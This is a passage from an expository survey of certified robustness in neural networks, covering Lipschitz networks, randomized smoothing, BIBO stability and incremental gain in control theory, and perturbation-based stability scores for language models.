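| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt (2026) | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet (2025) | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
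| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026) | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Both networks used generated images for the two CIFAR data sets. The 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network described in the previous section, from 2019, had a certified accuracy of 58.26% at 36/255, so certified accuracy at that perturbation size has risen by more than 23 points.

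Much of LipNeXt's lead over BRONet comes from size. In the table, the CIFAR version of LipNeXt has 512 million parameters, while BRONet's has 68 million. When Hu and colleagues trained a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters, without generated images, it certified 71.2% of CIFAR-10 at 36/255, compared with 70.6% for BRONet. The gap was larger at 108/255, where LipNeXt certified 45.9% and BRONet 42.5%.

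Hu and colleagues trained separate networks on the full ImageNet for two perturbation sizes. The one for ε = 36/255 labelled 57.0% of unperturbed images correctly and certified 41.2%, slightly more than BRONet's 40.7%. The one for ε = 1 certified 22.4% at that size, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network, but labelled only 41.0% of unperturbed images correctly.

These perturbations are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an ℓ2 change of 36/255 spread evenly over them moves each by about two-thirds of a level on the 0–255 scale. A change of the same ℓ2 size could instead move a single value by 36 levels.

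The ranking depends on ε here too. AOL, a 2022 network trained without generated images, certified 64.0%, 56.4% and 49.0% of CIFAR-10 at the three sizes. A LipNeXt with 256 million parameters, also trained without them, certified 73.2%, 58.8% and 43.3%. AOL overtakes LipNeXt somewhere between 72/255 and 108/255, but it was less accurate on unperturbed images, at 71.6% compared with 85.0%.

All these certificates assume exact arithmetic. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues checked the published code for GloRo, an earlier method for training and certifying Lipschitz networks, and found flaws. These flaws let one model count as certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on too many images for all those certificates to be correct. LipNeXt raises a related concern because it trains at low numerical precision and approximates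 its rotations. Hu and colleagues restore exact orthogonality once per pass through the training data, but the guarantee still depends on how accurately the computer does the calculations.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can impose smoothness on any classifier, without the special layers that LipNeXt and similar networks need. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the base classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes this method and Lipschitz networks as the current leaders in certified ℓ2 robustness.

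If the winning label has probability p under the noise, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64.

The formula follows from the flat boundary in the section on random noise. If an input lies at distance r from a flat boundary, its noisy copies keep their label with probability p = Φ(r/σ), so Φ⁻¹(p) = r/σ. Moving the input ε closer to the boundary therefore reduces Φ⁻¹(p) by ε/σ. For a given starting p, no other boundary shape can make p fall faster, so the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ for any base classifier. The label keeps its majority as long as p stays above one half, or equivalently as long as Φ⁻¹(p) stays above zero. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives the radius, just as dividing a margin by L does.

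The transformation makes the certificate stronger. The probability p also has a Lipschitz constant, 1/(σ√(2π)), which is about 0.80 for σ = 0.5. Using p directly would give a radius of (0.9 − 0.5)/0.80 = 0.50 instead of 0.64. Even at p = 1, this radius would be only 0.63, whereas σ Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

A second formula also uses the runner-up's probability. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). If the winner gets 45% of the votes, the runner-up gets 10%, and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.29. The simpler formula gives no certificate in this case because p₁ is below one half.

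In practice the experimenter can't know p exactly, so they use a lower confidence limit estimated from a finite number of votes. This limits the radius even when every vote agrees. With σ = 0.5 and a 0.1% risk of error, 1,000 unanimous votes give a radius of at most 1.23, 10,000 give 1.60 and 100,000 give 1.91, so each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before.

The second formula needs limits on several probabilities at once, and the chances of each limit being wrong can add up. A standard correction divides the permitted risk of error by the number of classes, which loosens the limits when there are many classes, such as ImageNet's 1,000. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* keeps the limits tighter by treating the unlikely classes as one group, so the risk is divided among only a few groups.

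Hu and colleagues say the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, while a Lipschitz network needs one, and note that most studies have therefore tested no more than 1,000 images. They also argue that even an error rate below 0.1% rules the method out where security is critical. That seems too strong, given that flaws in GloRo's code produced false certificates with no stated error rate. But the extra computation is a real obstacle for a system that has to respond quickly, because the vote is needed for the prediction as well as the certificate.

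The noise also makes the base classifier's task harder. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius of 0.64. Base classifiers therefore need training on noisy images or a denoiser in front of them, and recent systems use diffusion models as the denoiser. A larger σ gives larger radii for the same p, but it makes the images harder to recognise and so tends to lower p.

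An ℓ2 certificate also implies a weaker one under ℓ∞. If a perturbation changes no entry by more than ε, its ℓ2 length is at most ε√d, where d is the number of entries. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 on CIFAR-10 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.64/√3,072, or about 3/255, which is well below the usual 8/255.

### Do Lipschitz bounds limit what a network can learn?

Huster and colleagues argued in 2018 that penalising the layer product stops ReLU networks from learning functions they need. They add up the sizes of all the changes in a network's slope along a straight line through the input space, plus the size of the slope at each end. They show that under ℓ∞ this total is at most twice the layer product. For |x|, the slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and has size 1 at each end. The total is 4, so no ReLU network can represent |x| with a layer product below 2.

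More turns make the bound looser. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and ten turns has L = 1, but its total is 10 × 2 + 1 + 1 = 22, so the layer product must be at least 11. A sine wave also has L = 1, but it has infinitely many turns, so no network with a finite layer product can approximate it closely everywhere.

Their experiments supported this. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised its layer product. A stronger penalty at first enlarged the certified radii, but eventually it only reduced accuracy. The same happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting rather than failing to generalise, and adding layers helped little.

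The result is consistent with Huster and colleagues' proof, described in the previous section, that a function with a small L can accurately classify any fixed set of training examples. For 95% of the CIFAR-10 images they examined, the nearest image of another class was at least 4.58 away under ℓ2, so some Lipschitz function could certify a radius of 2.29 for all of these. The networks in the table above are tested at radii of 0.42 and below. However, such a function might memorise the training images, so 2.29 is not a realistic target for new ones.

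Later work removed the obstacle by changing the network. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that GroupSort networks with norm limits on their weights can approximate any Lipschitz function as closely as desired without exceeding its Lipschitz constant. The absolute value shows why sorting helps. The first layer again maps x to (x, −x) and has an ℓ∞ constant of 1. Sorting then puts |x| first, and the last layer picks out that entry, so the product of the layers' constants is 1 instead of 2.

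ReLU networks can do the same if they have residual layers, which add their input to their output. For example, the layer x − 2 ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, although adding the constants of its two parts gives an upper bound of 3. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region.

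Both replies leave gaps. The GroupSort theorem is for ℓ∞, while most certificates for these networks use ℓ2, and Brau and colleagues say that extending it to ℓ2 is not immediate. They also know of no such theorem for functions with more than one output, such as a ten-class classifier, which has ten. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

The experiments with LipNeXt are more encouraging about training. On 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at ε = 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, and its accuracy on unperturbed images from 40.5% to 51.7%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers added only 0.6 points of certified accuracy. On the smaller data sets, Hu and colleagues found the reverse of the 2018 problem. Larger networks trained without generated images had higher accuracy on unperturbed images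 but lower certified accuracy, which they attributed to overfitting on too little data.

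## Is a robust model the same as a BIBO-stable one?

Every network with a finite Lipschitz constant is BIBO stable, but a BIBO-stable network can still change its answer completely after a tiny perturbation. BIBO stability limits how large the outputs can get, whereas robustness depends on how much the outputs can differ between similar inputs. BIBO stability therefore guarantees very little for a classifier that labels one image at a time. It matters more for models that have a memory or work inside a feedback loop.

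### Bounded outputs are a weak requirement

Control theory deals with signals, which are values that vary over time, such as a voltage or a series of sensor readings. A signal is bounded if its size never exceeds some fixed number. A system is BIBO-stable if every bounded input gives a bounded output.

A feedforward classifier has no memory, so its output depends only on the current input. For a static map like this, BIBO stability means that inputs of limited size can't produce arbitrarily large outputs. A very steep sigmoid meets this condition:

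f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1000x)).

The outputs of f always lie between 0 and 1. But f(−0.01) is about 0.00005 and f(0.01) is about 0.99995, so moving the input by 0.02 changes the prediction from a confident "no" to a confident "yes".

Any classifier that outputs probabilities is BIBO stable for the same reason, including the ordinary ResNet-18 from the first section, whose accuracy fell to 0.0% under the strongest attacks. A static map is BIBO unstable only if its outputs grow without limit over some bounded set of inputs, as those of 1/x do near zero.

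A finite Lipschitz constant L rules this out. Comparing any input x with the zero input gives

size of f(x) ≤ size of f(0) + L × size of x.

If f has Lipschitz constant L and no input is larger than M, then no output is larger than the size of f(0) plus LM, so f is BIBO stable. This proof works for any finite L, including the steep sigmoid's L of 250.

### Gain starts from the zero input

Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, in *Input–Output Stability*, a handbook chapter, use a stricter definition of stability. They call a system stable if it has a gain function γ such that

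size of output ≤ γ(size of input),

where γ is continuous, never decreases and equals zero at zero. The inequality has to hold for the signals up to every moment in time. Small inputs must now produce small outputs, which the plain BIBO condition doesn't require.

A gain function γ is a curve of output size against input size. If f is a static map with f(0) = 0, then γ lies on or above D_0, the worst-case degradation curve at the input zero. For an image classifier, the zero input is a black image. We usually want to know how the output changes between a photograph and a slightly altered copy, and γ limits that change only loosely. If both images have size at most r, each output has size at most γ(r), so γ allows the outputs to be as much as 2γ(r) apart, however similar the images are.

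When γ is a straight line, γ(r) = Cr, the system has finite gain, and its gain is the smallest C for which the bound holds. The function x² has the gain function r² but no finite gain, because its output is x times its input and x can be arbitrarily large. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, requires a finite C in its definition of BIBO stability, so x² is not BIBO stable by that definition, even though it turns every bounded input into a bounded output.

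Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, looked for conditions that would guarantee both boundedness and continuity. Continuity is the part that resembles robustness, since it concerns small changes to an input that need not be zero. According to Chaffey, Forni and Sepulchre (2021), in *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis*, Zames noted that a nonlinear system can amplify some inputs more than others, and introduced the incremental gain to describe the worst case:

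incremental gain = the largest ratio of output difference to input difference, over all pairs of inputs.

For a static map, the incremental gain is the Lipschitz constant. Chaffey and colleagues write that "finite incremental gain" and "Lipschitz" are names from two fields for the same property, but that most later work on nonlinear systems measured gain relative to the zero input.

The function x·sin(x²) shows how much this choice can matter. Its output is never larger in magnitude than its input, so its gain is 1. But as x grows, the output swings between −x and x faster and faster. At x = 17.680 the output is −17.68, and at x = 17.769 it is 17.77. A change of 0.089 in the input changes the output by 35.4, about 400 times as much. This ratio grows without bound as x increases, so the incremental gain is infinite.

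Here are some functions for comparison:

| Function | Bounded outputs for bounded inputs? | Gain | Incremental gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | yes | 10 | 10 |
| x² | yes | infinite | infinite |
| 5 for every input | yes | infinite | 0 |
| x·sin(x²) | yes | 1 | infinite |
| Steep sigmoid moved to x = 1 | yes | about 1 | 250 |
| 1/x, with the value 0 at x = 0 | no | infinite | infinite |

The constant function has infinite gain because an input of zero produces an output of 5, although no perturbation changes that output. The moved sigmoid is the earlier one with its steep part at x = 1 and a tiny constant subtracted so that f(0) = 0. Its gain is only about 1 because an input of about 1 produces an output of about 1. The sigmoid in its original position, with 0.5 subtracted so that f(0) = 0, has a gain of 250. Moving the steep part leaves the function just as fragile but lowers its gain, because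 gain measures inputs and outputs from zero.

Gain and incremental gain are equal for linear systems. If H is linear, then H(u₁) − H(u₂) = H(u₁ − u₂), so the difference between two outputs is the output for the input u₁ − u₂. For the linear score with 10,000 inputs in the first section, both gains are 1 under ℓ2. Much of classical control theory concerns linear systems, which may be why it is easy to treat stability and robustness as one idea.

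### What changes when the model has a memory

A simple system with memory adds each new input to a multiple of its previous output:

y_t = a·y_(t−1) + u_t, starting from zero.

An input of 1 at one step adds 1 to the output at that step, a at the next, then a², a³ and so on. Dahleh and colleagues show that for any linear system whose rules don't change over time, the smallest gain for peak size is the sum of the absolute values of the system's response to such an input. For a = 0.9, the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Inputs between −1 and 1 can therefore push the output close to 10 but never beyond it.

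With a = 1 the system adds up all its inputs. A constant input of 1 produces 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, so the system isn't BIBO stable. With a = 1.1 even a single error at the start keeps growing.

| a | Limit on the output for inputs between −1 and 1 | Size of an early error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005 times the original |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.61 times |
| 1 | none | unchanged |
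| 1.1 | none | 117 times |

All four systems have a finite Lipschitz constant over any fixed number of steps. Over 50 steps, measuring inputs and outputs by their peak size, the constant is 9.95 for a = 0.9, 50 for a = 1 and about 1,164 for a = 1.1. A robustness test on 50-step sequences would therefore give a finite number for each system. To tell which are BIBO stable, the experimenter has to know whether the constant levels off as the sequences get longer.

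BIBO stability alone doesn't make a system with memory robust. Suppose the update is y_t = tanh(2y_(t−1) + u_t). The output always stays between −1 and 1, whatever the input. If the first input is 0.001 and all later inputs are zero, the output roughly doubles at each step while it is small, and settles near 0.957 after about 15 steps. If the first input is −0.001 instead, the output settles near −0.957. Smaller first inputs take longer to reach the same two values, so the incremental gain is infinite. The system doesn't have a gain function either, because the output doesn't shrink with the input.

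D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, study a property that excludes this behaviour. It limits the difference between two runs of a recurrent network by a sum of two terms. One depends on the difference between the starting states and dies away with time, and the other depends on the largest difference between the inputs. For y_t = 0.9y_(t−1) + u_t, the limit after t steps is

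0.9^t × (difference in starting states) + 10 × (largest difference in inputs).

The first term ensures that the effect of a bad starting state eventually fades, and the second is a degradation curve for whole input sequences. D'Amico and colleagues prove a sufficient condition on the network's weights. For a single tanh unit, the weight on the previous output must be between −1 and 1, so the example above, with a weight of 2, doesn't meet the condition.

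Recurrent networks can also have such a guarantee by design, as LipNeXt does with L = 1. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) describes a family of models in which two runs with the same inputs converge exponentially to each other, whatever their starting states. The designer can also set a limit on the incremental gain before training. Ordinary training methods work without extra constraints, because every setting of the free parameters yields a model with the guarantee. The family includes all feedforward deep networks and all stable linear systems.

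Whether a system is stable also depends on the norm. Dahleh and colleagues describe a system that repeats its first input forever. Measured by peak size, it is stable with a gain of 1, since the output is never larger than the largest input. But it is unstable under the ℓ2 norm, which adds up the squares over all time steps, because a single input of 1 has length 1 while the output 1, 1, 1, … has infinite length.

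Bounded outputs can also hide a growing internal state. Another of their examples has two internal quantities, p and q, where p changes at the rate q, and q changes at the rate p + u, where u is the input. The output is p − q. Subtracting the two rates shows that the output changes at the rate −(p − q) − u, so it decays towards zero when the input stops. But p + q changes at the rate (p + q) + u, so it usually grows exponentially. Someone who records only the output would see nothing wrong until p and q became too large for the computer to store.

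### Feedback loops

A model that steers a vehicle or controls a machine affects its own later inputs, so its errors can come back amplified even if the model is robust on its own. Suppose a network with L = 1 copies its input, and the machine it controls multiplies the network's output by 1.1 before returning it as the next input. This is the recurrence with a = 1.1, in which an early error grows 117-fold in 50 steps.

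The small-gain theorem gives a condition that prevents such growth. Suppose a system with incremental gain γ produces the output, and a second system with incremental gain λ feeds that output back into the input. Compare two runs whose external inputs differ by Δu and whose outputs differ by Δy. The first system receives an input difference of at most Δu + λΔy, so

Δy ≤ γ(Δu + λΔy).

If γλ is less than 1, moving the Δy terms to one side gives

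Δy ≤ γΔu / (1 − γλ).

The incremental gain of the whole loop is therefore at most γ/(1 − γλ), the bound that Chaffey and colleagues state for the ℓ2 norm. They also prove that the loop's output is then finite, which the short calculation above assumes. Zames proved in 1966 that a loop stays bounded if the gain around it is below 1, and he also proved a matching result for continuity.

The recurrence y_t = a·y_(t−1) + u_t is a loop of this kind. The forward system passes its input on unchanged, so γ = 1, and the feedback delays the output by one step and multiplies it by a. With a = 0.9, the theorem gives a bound of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which equals the exact gain. If a is 1 or more, the theorem gives no guarantee.

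The small-gain condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. In the loop y = 2(u − 2y), both gains are 2, so their product is 4, above the limit of 1. But solving for y gives y = 0.4u, which is stable. The theorem can't establish this because it uses only the sizes of signals and doesn't account for the minus sign, which makes the feedback oppose the output.

Teel and colleagues point out that stable parts can form an unstable loop. The copying network and the machine that multiplies by 1.1, for example, are each stable alone but unstable together. They also point out that a loop can be stable even if some of its parts aren't. The unstable system y_t = 1.1y_(t−1) + u_t becomes stable if a controller sets u_t = −0.5y_(t−1) + d_t, where d_t is an outside disturbance, because the system is then y_t = 0.6y_(t−1) + d_t, which has a gain of 2.5. Testing a model on a fixed set of inputs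 therefore can't show whether the loop around it is stable.

### Neural networks inside loops

Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) computed upper bounds on the incremental gain of feedback loops that contain a neural network, in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. They preferred incremental gain to ordinary gain partly because a network's bias terms can shift or remove the loop's equilibrium, so there may be no natural zero point to measure from.

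They compared three ways of getting a bound. The small-gain method summarises the network by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. The full semidefinite program keeps an inequality for every unit, as LipSDP does, and combines these with the equations of the system the network controls. Their new method keeps part of this link between network and system, but the size of the largest program it solves for the loop depends only on the widths of the network's last two layers, not on its depth.

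One test involved a simulated 12 kg spacecraft docking with another. A standard linear controller steers it, and a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units adds a correction. The strength of each of the two thrust channels can vary by up to 5%. The other tests used artificial systems with 50 units in each network layer. The table gives the lowest bound from each method:

| System | Small gain | New method | Full program |
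|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft docking | 1.79 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| One-dimensional system, 20 layers | 7.40 | 6.51 | 6.48 |
| One-dimensional system, 5,000 layers | 7.61 | 6.92 | out of memory |
| Five-dimensional system, 20 layers | 9.82 | 7.91 | 7.76 |
| Five-dimensional system, 5,000 layers | 10.29 | 7.72 | out of memory |

For the docking system, the bound of 1.15 means that if two runs start in the same state and their thrust disturbances differ by a signal of ℓ2 length 1, their positions and velocities differ by a signal of length at most 1.15. The small-gain bound of 1.79 is for the same spacecraft and network, so the extra 56% comes entirely from the method. All three figures are upper bounds, so the true incremental gain may be lower than 1.15. The number also depends on the units, because the output combines positions with velocities.

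For networks with 5,000 layers, the full program needed more than the laptop's 16 GB of memory. The new method lowered the small-gain bound by 9% for the one-dimensional system and 25% for the five-dimensional one. How much small gain overstates the sensitivity therefore depends on the system around the network, not only on the network's Lipschitz constant.

When there is no disturbance, the certificates also show that any two runs approach each other. The system may still never come to rest, because both runs can keep moving as they get closer. Wang and colleagues construct a loop that satisfies their condition but whose state never settles at a fixed point.

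### A control-theory defence against adversarial examples

Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, applied these ideas to image classifiers by treating each layer as a nonlinear system. They separate BIBO stability from the property they want, which they call "stable and robust". A system has this property if there is a gain γ such that, for any two inputs u₁ and u₂ in a region U,

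distance between outputs ≤ γ × distance between inputs.

This means that the incremental gain on U is finite. Rahnama and colleagues remark that this condition is more general than Lipschitz continuity, because it has to hold only locally and potentially allows for discontinuities. Whether they are right depends on which pairs of inputs the condition covers.

If one γ has to work for all pairs of inputs in U, the condition is exactly Lipschitz continuity on U. It rules out jumps in U, because inputs on either side of a jump can be arbitrarily close, and no finite γ is large enough for all such pairs. Like any local Lipschitz bound, the condition is weaker than Lipschitz continuity over the whole input space.

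Letting γ differ for each pair of inputs weakens the condition so much that it is almost empty, because for any two different inputs γ can be the ratio of the output distance to the input distance. The condition can also be weakened by keeping one input fixed, as with the anchored constant of Entesari and colleagues. This version allows discontinuities, but it limits only output changes measured from the fixed input. For example, a function that is 0 below x = 1 and 1 from there on satisfies the inequality with γ = 1 for every pair that includes x = 0, despite its jump at x = 1.

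Their training method limits the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, with a limit that can differ between layers. Two parameters for the whole network, δ and ν, then determine a bound on the output change:

output change ≤ √c × ε, where c = 1/δ² + 2ν/δ.

They tested this on a three-layer MNIST network with PGD attacks. The table shows the results for δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, along with the bound that the formula gives:

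| ε | Mean output change, ordinary network | Mean output change, new method | Published bound | √c × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.233 | 0.244 | 0.435 | 0.138 |
| 0.2 | 2.446 | 0.490 | 0.615 | 0.275 |
| 0.3 | 3.641 | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.413 |

The published bounds equal √(c × ε), not √c × ε. They would be correct if ε were the squared length of the perturbation, but the paper defines ε as the length, and the measured changes grow in proportion to it, as they should for a length. The measured averages are all well above the formula's bound. The same is true for the paper's two other settings of δ and ν. So unless the experiment measured ε in some other unit, these results contradict the theorem.

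Rahnama and colleagues observe that the output changes get closer to the published bounds as ε grows, and take this as a sign that the bounds are tight. But the bounds follow a square-root curve, which a rising straight line will eventually cross. If the output change kept growing at the same rate, it would pass the published bound at an ε of about 0.31.

The training method did make the curve flatter. At all three perturbation sizes, the output moved about a fifth as far as in the ordinary network, and about a seventh as far with the strictest setting. But limiting the weights can also shrink the margins between scores, so the network won't necessarily withstand perturbations five times as large. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with the method kept 61% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1 and 38% at ε = 0.4, compared with 57% and 34% after ordinary training. The attack took only one step along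 the gradient, so a stronger one could lower all four figures.

### "Stability" in the ISO documents

AI standards use the word "stability" in yet another sense. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the robustness of neural networks in its ISO/IEC 24029 series. The overview (ISO, 2021) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. The part on formal methods (ISO, 2023) treats stability and sensitivity as separate properties.

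A draft of the part on statistical methods (ISO, 2025) defines stability and sensitivity. An AI system is stable if its output stays the same under specified perturbations of the input. This corresponds to an unchanged label within a given ε, which is much stronger than requiring bounded output. The steep sigmoid is BIBO stable, but a classifier based on it is unstable in the ISO sense for inputs near zero. Sensitivity concerns whether the output stays within a certain range when the input varies, which is closer to a limit on D_x(ε). Neither term refers to signals over time.

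The draft covers feedback loops under a third term, reachability, which is whether a system controlled by the network can end up in a particular set of states. Stability and sensitivity tests treat each input as independent, while a reachability test needs a connected sequence of inputs. The draft warns that sampling these sequences can miss some that lead to those states. ISO lists this part as still under development, though voting on the draft has closed.

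The draft's examples of stability tests include changes to text as well as numerical noise. One test randomly swaps neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors and checks whether the output changes.

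## How can perturbation size be measured when the input is text?

The ISO draft's swapped-character test has no obvious perturbation size ε. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens as 0.5 lies between two pixel values. The smallest possible change to a text is one edit, and one edit can reverse its meaning. Here are three changes to "The shop is now open":

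| New text | Characters edited | Words altered | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is not open | 1 | 1 of 5 | reversed |
| The shop is nwo open | 2 | 1 of 5 | the same |
| Customers can go in already | more than 15 | 5 of 5 | about the same |

The first change is the smallest of the three by character count, but it is the only one that should change a model's answer. A test that allows any single edit would therefore penalise a model for correctly changing its answer. The same problem occurs with images when ε is large, but reducing ε usually solves it, whereas with text ε can't go below one edit.

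### What survives of the earlier definitions

Brau and colleagues define robustness and the Lipschitz condition for any inputs that have a distance between them, so both definitions still work when distance is counted in edits, but they are less informative. Two different texts are at least one edit apart and two labels are at most 1 apart, so the predicted label of any text classifier has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1, whereas a predicted label on images has no Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant for text is therefore informative only if it is well below 1.

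The single edit that changes the output most determines the Lipschitz constant L, just as the steepest point does on a convex domain. Any change of n edits is a chain of n single edits, so if the output distance obeys the triangle inequality, the total change in output is at most n times the largest change from one edit. There is no gradient with respect to the text itself, so an experimenter has to search for that edit by trying candidates.

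### Measures of input size

Maloyan's (2026) PhD thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, compares three distances. Hamming distance counts the positions where two token sequences of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, so it also works when the lengths differ. Semantic distance uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Maloyan suggests maximum perturbation sizes of 1–5 substitutions for Hamming distance, 1–10 edits for Levenshtein distance and 0.05–0.2 for semantic distance.

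Semantic distance can register the paraphrase about the shop as a small change, but it depends on a second model, which may make mistakes. Maloyan warns that embedding models disagree, especially on specialised subjects, and says that comparisons should use the same one throughout.

Edit distance also depends on the unit being counted. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways, so two inputs can have a character distance of zero but a large token distance. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) varies this token-only change in steps and uses typos as a comparison. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested an extreme case by making every character a separate token. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, while that of the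 much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

Most experiments with typos measure perturbation size as the number of typos, or of words with typos, divided by the number of words. This rate is easy to compare across texts of different lengths, but it ignores how each typo affects the text. People can judge those effects directly. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), people assessed whether texts with typos kept their original meaning and key information, and how readable and realistic they were. Such judgements come closest to what we want ε to measure, but they are too slow to collect for a search over millions of candidate edits.

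### Measures of output change

The output of a language model is also text, and each of the usual ways to compare two outputs misses something.

The most sensitive measure is the divergence between probability distributions. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two such distributions by how far each lies from their average. It is 0 if they are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they have no possible token in common. A divergence can reveal a change even when the wording stays the same, but calculating it requires the model's probabilities, and companies that sell access to models often don't provide all of them.

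Comparing finished answers doesn't require probabilities. Exact matching is too strict, since it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different. Embedding distances and human judgement are more tolerant but have the same weaknesses as they do for inputs.

Loss of task accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret, but it doesn't capture a change from one wrong answer to another. It can also miss changes in the question. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) reports that replacing Japanese words with others that sound the same lowered average accuracy by only 0.004, from 0.609, even though it often changed the sentence's meaning substantially. The models could apparently often infer the intended question. Typos that introduced wrong characters lowered accuracy much more.

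### A stability score for language models

Maloyan's stability score uses the divergence between distributions. Let x be a prompt and x′ an altered version of it. The model first answers x by always choosing the most likely next token. This gives a reference answer of T tokens. The experimenter then places the beginning of that answer after x and after x′, compares the probabilities of the next token, and repeats this for every position:

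D(x, x′) = the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over the T positions.

The score is

R = the average over prompts x of [1 − the largest D(x, x′) over all x′ within distance ε of x].

A score of 1 means that no permitted change affects the probabilities. Without the reference answer, one early difference in wording would make all the later positions hard to compare.

Maloyan's discrete counterpart of a Lipschitz constant is the largest D that the smallest edit can cause. Two results connect sensitivity of this kind to R. One says that if R = 1 − δ, the worst-case divergence averages δ over prompts. By Markov's inequality, the share of prompts whose worst-case divergence exceeds τ is then at most δ/τ. The other goes in the opposite direction. If D(x, x′) ≤ L × distance(x, x′) for every change up to ε, then

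R ≥ 1 − Lε.

With L = 0.02 and ε = 3 edits, R is at least 0.94. Maloyan notes that this bound follows directly from substituting the Lipschitz condition into the definition of R.

However, the condition has to hold for every change up to ε, and checking single edits isn't enough. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 100% to 50% after one edit and to 0% after a second, with "no" taking the rest. Each edit causes a divergence of 0.31, but together they cause a divergence of 1, which is more than the sum of 0.62. The argument about chains of edits fails here because the Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. An L of 0.31 from single edits would imply a score of at least 0.38 for this prompt at ε = 2, but the actual score is 0.

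### What the averages hide

The score takes the worst perturbation of each prompt, but it averages over prompts and over positions in the answer. Both averages can hide large changes. Suppose two models each answer 100 prompts:

- Every prompt for model A has a worst-case divergence of 0.05.
- For model B, 95 prompts have a divergence of 0, and the other five have a divergence of 1.

Both models score 0.95. Markov's inequality implies only that at most 10% of prompts can have a divergence above 0.5, and both models satisfy this bound.

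Averaging over positions can hide even more. Suppose a 50-token answer includes the words "are safe to combine", and a small change to the prompt moves all the probability at one position from "safe" to "not". The reference answer continues as before, so the other 49 positions may agree perfectly. If they do, D is 1/50, or 0.02. If every prompt behaved like this, the model would score 0.98 even though its advice had been reversed each time.

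### The score for GPT-4o-mini

Maloyan estimated the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini using 20 prompts and five altered versions of each. The alterations inserted a word, changed the word order or varied the punctuation, at a Levenshtein distance of 1 or 2. Scores averaged 0.115, with a standard deviation of 0.139, and ranged from 0.005 to 0.540. Only 5% of the altered prompts produced exactly the same answer as the original.

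If 0.115 were the true score at ε = 2, the inequality above would require L to be at least 0.44, almost half of the automatic limit of 1. But the experiment didn't use a shared reference answer, because the model was available only through an online service. GPT-4o-mini wrote each answer freely, and Maloyan compared the probabilities position by position. If only one answer begins with "Sure", its later words are shifted by one place and look different even if the answers are otherwise identical. This could make the score much too low.

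The score is also pushed up because the service returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which Maloyan notes underestimates the divergence. The worst of five alterations may also be far from the worst possible one. The experiment ran each original and altered prompt only once, 120 calls in all, so it had no control for variation between identical runs. Online services don't always repeat an answer exactly, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with the edits. The result shows that the exact wording of the answers is very sensitive to small edits, but gives little evidence about whether their meaning changed.

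### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

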